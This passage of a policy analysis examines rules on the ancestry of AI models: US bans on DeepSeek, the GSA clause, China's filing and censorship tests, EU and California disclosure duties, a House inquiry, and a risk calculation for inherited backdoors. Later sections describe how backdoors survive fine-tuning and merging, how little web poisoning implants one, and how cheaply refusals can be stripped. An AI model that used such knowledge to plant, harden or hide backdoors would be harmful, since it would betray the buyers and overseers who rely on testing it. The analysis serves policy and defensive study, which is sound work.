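The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use, proposed a much broader ban in 2026. The first draft of its AI clause, in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to use only "American AI Systems", defined as those "developed and produced in the United States". Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* quotes a further ban on "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities", and notes that this ban would have covered parts of foreign open-source models.

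That would have been the strictest kind of ancestry rule. It would have barred fine-tunes of Mistral's French model as well as fine-tunes of DeepSeek's. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* argues that it may be impossible to separate American systems from foreign ones, because a typical system might combine an American company's model with data labelled in Kenya, open-source parts from laboratories around the world, and chips made in Taiwan. This objection is somewhat persuasive for weights and training data, but weaker for chips, since a rule could leave hardware out of its scope.

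GSA dropped the strict version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* explains that the revised draft required contractors only to "maximize" their use of language models that met certain criteria. Under those criteria, a US-incorporated company had to develop, manage and operate the model. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the draft also excluded core models developed or operated by entities under the direction, influence or control of an adversary's government, and models whose data a foreign government could demand. It allowed "incidental" foreign components, including open-source ones.

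Whether an American fine-tune of Qwen meets these criteria depends on whether the "core model" is the finished model or its base. The company that sells the fine-tune is American, can keep the data in the United States and may have done a great deal of training, but the weights it started from make up nearly the whole product.

GSA released the final clause in October as a temporary change to its rules, which let agencies use it before the formal rulemaking, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It took effect on October 19. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is an important feature and processes government data. It doesn't apply to a model that a contractor uses only on its internal systems, but section 1532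 can cover such a model if the contractor uses it for defence work.

The final clause distinguishes three kinds of open model. In a "Fully Open Model", the public can inspect the architecture, weights, code and training data. An "Open-Weight Model" has public weights but not the training code and data. An "Open-LLM Component" is free, open-source software that anyone may study, modify and redistribute. For fully open models or open-source components, contractors don't have to pass the clause's requirements on origin and foreign control down to subcontractors.

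As Wiley describes it, this exemption doesn't mention open-weight models, the category that best fits DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. Weights under a permissive licence probably don't count as an open-source component, though a supplier might argue that they do. The definition refers to source code, and GSA had little reason to define open-weight models separately if it meant to treat them the same way. A subcontractor that uses OLMo, whose developers publish the training data, therefore has a better claim to the exemption than one that uses Llama, although both models are American. The exemption depends on how much of a model outsiders can inspect, so it is closer to a disclosure rule than a rule about origin.

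### States and other countries

Several US states restricted DeepSeek before the federal government did. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports executive action in Texas, New York and Virginia, and bills in Georgia and Kansas that would have kept DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models off state-issued devices. Virginia's order, *EO 46* (2025), bans the DeepSeek app and "any other application developed by DeepSeek" from state equipment and wireless networks. Like section 6604, the order covers applications, so a Virginia agency running R1's weights in another company's program could argue that it didn't apply.

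Governments elsewhere were also mainly worried about data. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data in January 2025. South Korea restricted access to DeepSeek on government computers the next month because of its data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times. Banning an app is a reasonable response to that problem, whether or not the ancestry of the weights matters. Such a ban doesn't restrict use of the weights themselves, but that is a gap only if the government is also worried about the model's behaviour.

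### China's filing requirement

China has also restricted which models a company can build on, but by requiring approval instead of banning named developers. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a company to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities if it offers the Chinese public a service capable of influencing public opinion. The measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

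In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which providers use to assess themselves before filing. It required providers building on another party's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025 and may have changed this requirement.

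This requirement is much closer to a rule about ancestry than section 1532 is, because a derivative's status depends on its base's. It doesn't mention the base developer's nationality. Meta could in principle file Llama, but Llama would then have to meet Chinese standards for political content. A Chinese company that fine-tuned an unfiled Llama model and offered it to the public would break the requirement even if its own product gave only approved answers.

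The 2024 document set numerical tests for those answers. A provider had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including threats to "core socialist values", and at least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer, which included questions about China's political system and history.

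That limit on refusals may help explain why, in Naseh and colleagues' tests, R1 gave a stock answer far more often than it refused. A model that refused every question about Chinese politics would exceed the limit, so the safest way to comply is to give the approved answer.

Chinese regulators are therefore using ancestry to encourage some of the same behaviour that American buyers want to avoid. Ancestry is unreliable for either purpose, since later training can greatly change how much a model censors. Chinese regulators partly allow for this by requiring a new service to undergo its own assessment even if its base model is already filed. The Pentagon's ban has no equivalent step, so passing a test can't exempt a model fine-tuned from a banned one.

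### Seven products under three rules

The table applies three of these rules to seven products. The entries for section 1532 apply to a contractor that uses the product to perform a defence contract. Those for the Homeland Security order apply to a civilian agency that has the product on its systems, and those for China apply to a company that offers it to the public under the 2024 requirement. The US entries do not account for waivers or exceptions.

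| Product | Section 1532 | Homeland Security order | China's filing requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's hosted service | Banned | Banned | Allowed if DeepSeek has filed it |
| DeepSeek's weights, run locally | Banned | Banned, though most of the stated reasons don't apply | Allowed if DeepSeek has filed the model and the new service passes its own assessment |
| American fine-tune of R1 | Unclear: "developed by" could refer to the base or to the finished model | Probably banned as a third-party product | Same as for the original weights |
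| Llama model distilled by DeepSeek | Banned | Banned | Unclear: DeepSeek made the model, but its base is Meta's |
| Llama model that an American company distilled from R1 | Probably allowed | Unclear: "implementations" has no definition | Not allowed unless Meta has filed the Llama base |
| American model trained from scratch, partly on DeepSeek text | Probably allowed | Unclear: no minimum amount | Allowed if the developer has filed the model; DeepSeek's text makes no difference under this sentence |
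| Merge of DeepSeek's Llama distillation with an American fine-tune of Llama | Unclear: no minimum share of weights | Probably banned as a third-party product | Unclear: may require filing for each parent or only for the shared base |

Suppose an American company used DeepSeek's recipe and collected the same examples to train the same Llama base. Its model could be almost identical to DeepSeek's Llama distillation and would carry much the same risks, apart from anything DeepSeek might have added deliberately during training. A defence contractor could probably use the American company's model but not DeepSeek's. That makes sense if the aim is to keep DeepSeek's staff away from the weights, but not if the aim is to keep out the political biases of DeepSeek's models, which both distillations would have learned from the same examples.

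Suppose the American developer gives DeepSeek's distillation a 10% share of the merge. A literal reader of section 1532 could count the merged model as partly DeepSeek's AI, and would have to do the same at 1%. Setting a minimum percentage wouldn't rule out the risk, since a backdoor designed to survive merging can still work at a 10% share, at least in image models.

The US rules also miss products built on Chinese models from companies other than DeepSeek and High Flyer. The Homeland Security order doesn't cover Cursor's Composer 2, an American fine-tune of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Section 1532 would affect Composer 2 only if the Secretary of Defense issued guidance against Moonshot's models. Even then, Cursor's maker could argue, as Perplexity could about R1 1776, that an American company had developed the product.

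## Rules and proposals that require disclosure of ancestry

Bans on DeepSeek work only if buyers know whose weights a product contains. Anysphere, the American company behind Cursor, sold its Composer 2 model under its own name. The public learned that the model had a Chinese base only after an independent developer identified it, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A disclosure rule would allow such a product to stay on the market but require the supplier to disclose what went into it. The European Union and California already have such rules. Most of the recent federal proposals in the United States concern only Chinese models.

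### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market (the model's "provider"), wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model with about a billion weights typically reaches that figure.

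The provider must keep technical documentation that the authorities can request, and give a version of it to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a form for this documentation. In a field called "model dependencies", the provider names any earlier general-purpose models that it fine-tuned or otherwise modified. In another field, it describes the models it used to generate synthetic data. A hospital that buys a finished chatbot has no right to the form, because it isn't building the model into a system of its own.

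The provider must also publish a summary of the training content on the Commission's template, which again has a space for parent models. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that providers must state whether they used synthetic data from other models, name those models and describe their training origins. As written, these requirements cover the base checkpoint, the teacher models and the parents of a merged model.

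The entry on synthetic data has gaps, though. It excludes the use of AI models to clean or enrich data, according to *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* by the compliance vendor ISMS.online. A developer that has another company's model reword billions of web pages could call that enrichment. The entry also covers only data that the provider generated or commissioned, so DeepSeek would not have to list OpenAI's models just because its web crawl contained their answers. If a developer trains on a public file of R1's answers, the file belongs under public datasets, where a reader might not recognise it as R1's output.

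The template is also vague about amounts. In the summary for Apertus (2026), a Swiss open model, the options for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The developers added a figure of about 17 trillion. If a provider ticks only the middle box, the actual amount could fall anywhere in a ten-thousandfold range. The boxes also cover all text together, so they don't show how much came from each teacher model.

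Copyright concerns explain much of this design. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the purpose as transparency that helps people exercise their rights, especially over intellectual property and personal data. *Recital 107* of the EU AI Act accordingly calls for a summary that is broad in scope but not technically detailed, and that takes trade secrets into account. Such a summary may be enough for a publisher who wants to know whether a developer used its books, but a security team needs to know the exact checkpoint, which a family name such as Qwen doesn't identify.

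If an open-source model's licence is permissive enough and the model doesn't pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider can skip the technical documentation but must still publish the summary. The Commission accepts hardly any restrictions on use beyond requiring attribution and sharing under similar terms. DeepSeek's MIT licence could qualify, while Meta's Llama licence, which restricts some uses, probably doesn't. The EU may therefore require more paperwork for an American open-weight model than for a Chinese one, for reasons unrelated to risk.

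These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began, such as Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would have postponed rules for high-risk AI systems without changing these dates.

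### The one-third threshold

Most people who publish a derivative owe the EU no disclosure at all. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission compares the compute used in training:

compute for the modification > ⅓ × compute for the original model.

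For many large language models, the guidelines approximate training compute as C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. If the modifier trains all the same weights, 6P is the same for the original training and the modification, so the test is whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

Meta trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company would have to train it on another 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. DeepSeek used at most about 13 billion tokens for its Llama distillation. The table compares this distillation with three other derivatives, assuming that each of the 40,000 prompts behind R1 1776 and its answer totaled 5,000 tokens.

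| Derivative | Original training | Further training | Share of original | Over one third? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 15 trillion tokens | 13 billion tokens | 0.09% | No |
| R1 1776 | 14.8 trillion tokens | 0.2 billion tokens | 0.001% | No |
| The Llama 2 derivative in Zhu and colleagues' tests | 2 trillion tokens | 750 billion tokens | 37.5% | Yes |
| Composer 2 | One quarter of total compute | Three quarters of total compute | 300% | Probably |

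Lee Robinson of Cursor said in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the compute used for Composer 2 went into its base model. If so, the EU threshold would make Anysphere a provider that has to name Moonshot's model. But reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute to generate attempts at a task, and for ordinary models the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights. If only a ninth of Anysphere's share counted, Composer 2 would be right at the threshold.

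If a company doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original developer used, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. An ordinary 70-billion-weight model reaches the lower figure after about 79 billion tokens, compared with 5 trillion under the normal rule for Llama, so the test is about 63 times stricter for a modifier who can't find out the base model's compute. DeepSeek's distillation would have fallen below this lower threshold too.

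The threshold doesn't measure how much a model's behaviour has changed. Perplexity removed R1's stock political answers with about a thousandth of a percent of the original training. Naseh and colleagues trained a Qwen model to censor the topic of Taiwan with only 30 examples. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports an estimate that cutting the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% cost $4,400. A buyer would want to know about all three changes, but the makers of such models would normally not have to disclose anything to the EU.

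The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, and under the guidelines few modifications may currently qualify. The Commission expects more to qualify as companies use more compute to modify models. A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model documents only its modification, so a reader would need the original provider's documents for the rest.

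According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the threshold applies only to those who modify another developer's model. If a developer continues training its own model, the Act still treats it as the same model, however much it changes. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 from the same base, so they could count as one model, even though they handle political questions differently.

Merging needs almost no computation. Averaging two 70-billion-weight models takes a few hundred billion operations and no training. But under the guidelines, the parents' training counts toward the merged model's total, and the law presumes systemic risk if that total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A merge of two Llama 3.3 70B fine-tunes would exceed this threshold if their shared original training counted twice (1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP) but not if it counted once (6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Counting it once makes more sense because Meta did that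 training only once, but the guidelines don't address shared parents.

For distillation, the same calculation counts the compute used to generate the student's data, unless that data is public, but not the compute used to train the teacher. DeepSeek's R1 uses about 37 billion weights for each token, at roughly two operations per weight, so generating the 4.3 billion tokens for the Llama distillation took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, not counting answers that DeepSeek discarded. That is about 1/20,000 of the compute Meta used to train Llama, so a teacher can shape a student's behaviour while adding very little to its compute total.

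A company can also become a provider without training a model. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from its model's distribution, and another company builds the model into a product it sells there, that company takes on the provider's duties, including documenting a model whose training it did not observe.

### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers to post a summary of the datasets used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The law covers free and paid systems released since the start of 2022. The summary must include, among other things, the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted works or personal information.

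The law has no compute threshold. It counts anyone who substantially modifies a system as a developer, and this expressly includes retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes the system's function or performance. DeepSeek's Llama distillation would easily meet this definition, although it falls far short of the EU's compute threshold.

However, AB 2013 requires much less information about ancestry. Its required disclosures do not include the base checkpoint. Developers must state whether they used synthetic data but need not name the model that generated it. Anysphere could describe its own coding data for Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi, because the law covers data "used by the developer" and Moonshot did the earlier training. Someone who merges two models without further training uses no data and would have almost nothing to report.

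xAI sued in December 2025 to block California's AB 2013. It argued that the training data summaries the law requires would destroy its trade secrets, taking its property without compensation, and that the law compelled it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had not identified specific secrets that compliance would reveal. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably rely on California's general law against unfair competition.

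### Voluntary records

On Hugging Face, an uploader can name one or more parents in the "base model" field of the model card, the page that describes a model. The uploader can mark the relationship as a fine-tune, adapter, quantised version or merge. There is no matching field for a teacher. The closest is the list of training datasets, which reveals the teacher only if the uploader names the dataset and the dataset's page names the model that generated it. As described earlier, fewer than a third of models have the base-model tag.

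Two standard formats for an AI bill of materials can record more. In SPDX 3.0, which the Linux Foundation maintains, the author lists models and datasets as separate items and states how they are related. The record for DeepSeek's Llama distillation could include these links:

- R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a descendant of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.
- R1-Distill-Llama-70B was trained on a set of reasoning examples.
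- An intermediate R1 checkpoint generated those examples.

A program could follow the last two links to find the teacher. But SPDX has no specific label for a teacher, so the author has to think to list the dataset separately and link it to the model that generated it. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, lets an author list a model's ancestors in a "pedigree" section, including several for a merge. It also has a place for training datasets, but no dedicated entry for a teacher.

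These fields are optional in both formats, and a complete record can go out of date. If a chatbot supplier switches from Llama to Qwen, the customer's contract and bill of materials may stay the same. The G7's cybersecurity working group has also promoted bills of materials for AI, but its guidance is voluntary.

Developers who publish weights often disclose much less about training. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases included the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. An outsider trying to identify those models' teachers would therefore have to rely on partial descriptions.

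### The House investigation of Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash

On November 20, 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China released a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Their inquiry began in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, and they added DoorDash in July. All three companies provided documents and briefed the committees' staff.

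Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, according to IANS. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it uses only a limited number of Chinese ones.

DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months, but said it could replace most of the others almost immediately.

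Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. This supports the committees' finding that use of Chinese models is hard to track, because there may be no contract or invoice. DoorDash could still count the models its own engineers had deployed, but it would have more trouble with a model inside another supplier's tool, because the supplier might not know which model it was built on either. The chairmen warn in the report, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, that companies can adapt and rename a model and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin.

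The three companies don't show how common this is, and the committees describe them as "illustrative, not exhaustive". The parts of the report that Bot Mutiny read contain no allegation that any of them broke a law. The committees also say that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading open-model site over the past year. That is much more than the 17.1% that Longpre and colleagues found in 2025, but their figure covered only models less than a year old and counted them by publisher. Downloads are also a loose measure of use, because one company may download a model many times for tests while another downloads it once and serves millions of customers.

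*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a standard for where models come from and an AI bill of materials among the report's 12 recommendations, one group of which has the heading "Know What Is Running". The bill of materials would help buyers identify the models behind a product and trace their origins, according to IANS. The idea isn't limited to Chinese models, so a customer could use it to learn that a product descends from Llama as easily as from Qwen.

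Other recommendations do depend on nationality. The chairmen want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the federal ban. A contractor would need good ancestry records to comply with such a ban, but it would also have a reason to keep them vague, since it could lose the contract by admitting that its model was built on Qwen.

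### Disclosure of Chinese models only

Two days before the House report, Reuters described a narrower plan in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Three people said the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage the use of these models without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support in the administration or would become a formal rule.

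The plan would apply to companies that use models, whereas the EU and California place duties on developers. It could therefore reveal uses that a developer's documents would miss, such as Airbnb's support assistant. But the administration would have to decide what counts as using a Chinese model. Airbnb's customised Qwen is an easy case. It is harder to say whether a bank should post a notice because its programmers use Composer 2, or whether a Llama model trained on R1's answers counts as Chinese.

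Under any definition of Chinese AI, a company that built its product on a faulty American model would have no notice to post. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research showing that country-of-origin labels can hide a model's upstream dependencies, inherited behaviours and security risks. A notice reading "contains Chinese AI" would also be too vague for a customer checking for a particular weakness, because Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek models have different weaknesses. A notice giving the models' names and versions would be more useful.

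A public notice is better suited to pressuring companies, which the officials reportedly wanted to do. The government might have to post one itself. Reuters had reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

The timing may hurt the plan's chances. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, the chairmen released their report hours after Trump returned from a notably warm meeting with President Xi Jinping. John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, welcomed the disclosure plan as an important step. China's embassy objected to politicising trade and technology.

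A bill that advanced in Congress in September also singles out Chinese models. It would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Another pending bill, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners subpoena records of the works used in training. It would apply to developers of any nationality, but it covers copyrighted works, not parent models. Both bills will lapse if they don't become law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

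*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants developers to tell the US government how they use AI to build new models. The framework could cover teacher models from any country. An obvious case would be using one model to write the next model's training data. AI can also help by writing code or running experiments, but this doesn't make it an ancestor of the new model in the usual sense.

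The table compares the main rules, formats and proposals.

| Measure | Status | Who tells whom | Base checkpoint | Teachers and synthetic data | Merges | Which countries' models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU technical documentation | In force | Provider to authorities and to companies that build on the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the merger counts as a provider | Any |
| EU public summary | In force | Provider to the public | Yes | Yes, but not text found by crawling | Yes, if the merger counts as a provider | Any |
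| California's AB 2013 | In force | Developer to the public | No | Whether used, but not which model | No | Any |
| Hugging Face model card | Voluntary | Uploader to the public | Yes | Only through a named dataset | Yes | Any |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | Voluntary | Usually supplier to customer | Yes | Possible, with no dedicated field | Yes | Any |
| House committees' bill of materials | Proposed | Supplier to buyer | Yes | Depends on how the standard defines origin | Depends on the standard | Any, alongside bans on Chinese models |
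| White House and Treasury plan | Under discussion | Company using the model to the public | Only if Chinese | Unclear | Unclear | China only |

### Trade secrets, unknown parents and cost

Developers most often object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. xAI makes this objection about datasets, which can take a great deal of money and skill to assemble. Naming a base checkpoint reveals much less. DeepSeek named the bases of all six of its distilled models, and competitors still had to collect their own training examples. A developer that wants to keep even the name private could give it to regulators and customers in confidence, as the EU allows for technical documentation.

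Disclosing teachers is more sensitive because it can reveal how a developer got a particular ability. It may also amount to admitting a breach of terms, since OpenAI and other companies forbid customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing ones. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites a September 2026 advisory in which US agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale. A developer that used fraudulent accounts to collect a teacher's answers is unlikely to name that teacher on a public form, and comparing weights wouldn't identify the teacher. A disclosure rule will therefore mostly reveal teachers whose use was permitted, unless regulators can also inspect training records.

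Some developers don't know all of a model's parents. The person who uploaded the base model may not have said where it came from, and nobody can list every model whose answers ended up in a web crawl. This is a good reason not to demand a complete ancestry, but a weaker reason not to ask for any, because a developer always knows which file it started training from and which models it used to generate training data. It can give the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does, and write "unknown" for anything earlier.

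If a rule accepts "unknown" as an answer, developers could be tempted not to ask about a model's ancestry. The rule can counter this by treating missing information less favourably, much as the EU's fallback threshold does for missing compute figures. A buyer could also require extra testing for a model with an unknown base. This would burden honest developers who built on a poorly documented model, but they are also the ones who can most easily choose a different base next time.

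The burden of disclosure depends on who has to file. Hugging Face users created about 1.15 million models in 2025. If each needed ten minutes of paperwork, the total would be about 191,000 hours, or 95 years of full-time work, much of it for experiments that nobody else uses. The Commission's high threshold exempts nearly all of these people, but it also exempts companies that sell lightly modified models to thousands of customers. A duty to name the base when selling a product would cover those companies but not hobbyists. The supplier could usually meet it with one line, written when it chose the base. Doing this later can mean much more work, because the company would have to trace the base of every product it had already built or bought.

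## The arguments over risk and nationality

Supporters and opponents of origin-based rules are often arguing about different risks. Anyone can find out whether a model refuses questions about Taiwan by asking it, without knowing the developer's nationality. But a well-designed backdoor may go undetected in every test a buyer can afford, and the buyer then has to rely on other facts, such as who made the model and what it was made from.

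### What makes a fact a risk indicator

A risk indicator is a fact that changes the probability of harm after the buyer has counted the other available evidence. In symbols, a fact F is a risk indicator if

P(harm | F and other evidence) ≠ P(harm | other evidence).

Before CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for hijacking, a buyer who had read the DeepSeek results could reasonably have expected another Chinese model to do badly too. After the test, the developer's country added little to what the buyer knew about that risk, at least for the kinds of attack that CAISI tried. A model's origin can therefore indicate risk before the model is tested and stop doing so after a good test.

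### A worked example with two parents

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two products fine-tuned from different parents. The chance that somebody planted a backdoor is 1% for parent A and 0.1% for parent B. A backdoor survives fine-tuning 30% of the time, a rate within the range Zhan and colleagues measured. The buyer's test catches half of the surviving backdoors and gives no false alarms. The 1%, the 0.1% and the test's success rate are made up.

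In 100,000 such pairs, 1,000 of the A products would have a backdoored parent, and 300 of those would inherit the backdoor. The test would catch 150 and miss 150, so about 0.15% of the A products that pass would still contain a backdoor. Of the B products, 100 would have a backdoored parent, 30 would inherit the backdoor and the test would miss 15, so about 0.015% of those that pass would contain one.

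More generally, let p be the chance of a backdoor in the parent, s the chance that it survives, and d the chance that the test detects it. Then

risk after a clean test = ps(1 − d) / (1 − psd) ≈ ps(1 − d).

The test halves both risks, from 0.3% to 0.15% for A and from 0.03% to 0.015% for B. A is still ten times as risky as B, so the parent's identity still indicates risk, but the difference between the two products has fallen from 0.27 percentage points to 0.135. A test that caught 99% of backdoors would reduce the risks to 0.003% and 0.0003%. The ratio would still be ten, but choosing B over A would avoid fewer than three backdoors in 100,000 products. Someone who looked only at the ratio would think ancestry was just as important however good the tests became.

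Nationality affects only p in this calculation, because the survival rate depends on how the second developer trained the derivative and the detection rate depends on the test. Of these numbers, p also has the least data behind it. The studies described earlier mostly used backdoors that researchers had planted themselves, so they don't estimate how often developers plant them.

Collecting the data would be hard. If investigators checked 300 Chinese parent models with a perfect test and found nothing, the true rate of backdoors could still be almost 1%. With a test that catches only half of backdoors, they would need about 600 clean results to reach the same conclusion. Anyone who thinks Chinese parent models are ten times as likely to contain a backdoor is therefore relying on a judgement about governments and companies, which may be sensible, rather than on a count of backdoors.

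The example also covers only the presence of a backdoor, which does no harm until somebody triggers it. An intelligence service is more likely to trigger one against a defence ministry than against a holiday-rental site, so the same weights can carry different risks for different buyers.

### The case for counting nationality

Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek relies mainly on the argument that China can legally compel companies to help it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. The argument applies to weights as well as data, since an official could tell a developer to alter a model before releasing it, and the developer might be unable to refuse or warn anyone.

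Officials who can compel a developer to change its model can't change a copy that a buyer already has. A buyer who keeps one version of the weights and checks its hash is exposed only to what officials demanded before that release, but each update renews the risk.

Governments elsewhere also put pressure on AI developers. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, if the company did not accept new contract terms. A buyer in France could cite this as a reason to distrust American models. The American answer is that Anthropic could refuse publicly and sue, and that it won in one court. A Chinese developer would find it much harder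 to refuse publicly or sue. The difference is real but one of degree, and it comes from the legal system a developer works under, so nationality is a rough guide to how easily a government can compel a developer.

A separate argument is that the Chinese state directs its AI companies even without a specific order. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that Beijing could stop companies from publishing weights, and notes that Chinese models are released with some political discipline built in. The censorship tests described earlier support the second point.

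Webster describes a Chinese government that has not yet decided how to balance openness against control, and doesn't argue that it plants anything hidden. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source and also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster lists what China gains from open releases, including goodwill abroad, customers for its cloud companies, and cheap competition for American developers that charge high prices. A discovered backdoor would put these gains at risk. That is a fairly good reason to doubt that Beijing would want a crude backdoor in every copy of Qwen, but a weaker reason to rule out a narrow one that almost nobody would ever trigger.

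The best argument for counting nationality is that a hostile state has both the motive and the skill to plant backdoors that tests miss. If so, the worked example understates the risk from parent A, because it uses the same survival and detection rates for both parents. Suppose A's attacker hardened the backdoor so that it survives 74% of the time, as one of Zhan and colleagues' did, and the test catches only 10% of such backdoors. The risk after a clean test is then about 0.67%, or 44 times the risk for B.

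The reply is that s and d now depend on the attacker's skill, which isn't tied to nationality. A disgruntled engineer at an American company could harden a backdoor too. Nationality still matters if one assumes that a skilled attack would most likely come from a state, and that China's intelligence services could most easily carry one out through a Chinese developer. Neither assumption is unreasonable. But the argument gets stronger as the tests get weaker, and no clean test result can refute it, so a government that relies on it should at least say what evidence would change its mind.

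Among officials, Homeland Security and the chairmen of the two House committees come closest to this position, since the bans they support apply regardless of how an individual model performs in tests. Commerce Secretary Lutnick has gone further and objected to relying on foreign AI in general.

### The case against

Opponents can point out that weights running on a buyer's own hardware send no data back to the developer. This addresses most of Homeland Security's stated reasons, described earlier, but not the worry about backdoors, since a model can do harm without sending anything. If a coding model writes a flaw into a website, an attacker who knows about the flaw can later break in through the site. An agent with internet access could also act on a hidden instruction directly. The buyer can limit this risk by restricting what the agent may do, and that precaution works for models from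 any country.

Poisoned web pages are a problem for nationality rules because they can affect any developer that trains on public text. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to implant a simple backdoor. If such poisoning adds half a percentage point to p for both parents, A's chance of a backdoor rises to 1.5% and B's to 0.6%. After a clean test, the risks are about 0.225% and 0.09%, so A is now only two and a half times as risky as B.

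The difference between them, however, is still 0.135 percentage points, so the benefit of switching from A to B hasn't changed. But B is now six times as risky as it was, and a rule based on nationality does nothing about that. Supporters of a ban can add that an insider's backdoor is more likely to survive, because a developer controls all of training while an outsider controls a few pages. That would again show up in s and d.

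Attention is limited too. If a buyer regards the American model as safe and doesn't test it, the comparison is between a tested foreign model and an untested domestic one. With the same survival rate for both, the tested model is the safer of the two whenever

p(foreign) / p(domestic) < 1 / (1 − d).

If a test catches half of backdoors, the untested domestic product is the better choice only if the foreign parent is more than twice as likely to contain one. If the test catches 90%, the foreign parent must be more than ten times as likely. In the original example it is exactly ten times as likely, so the two products would be equally risky, at 0.03% each. Cisco makes a similar criticism, without the arithmetic, in its research on country-of-origin labels, described earlier. A government can avoid the problem by testing American models as well as banning Chinese ones, but section 1532 of the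 defence act doesn't require such tests.

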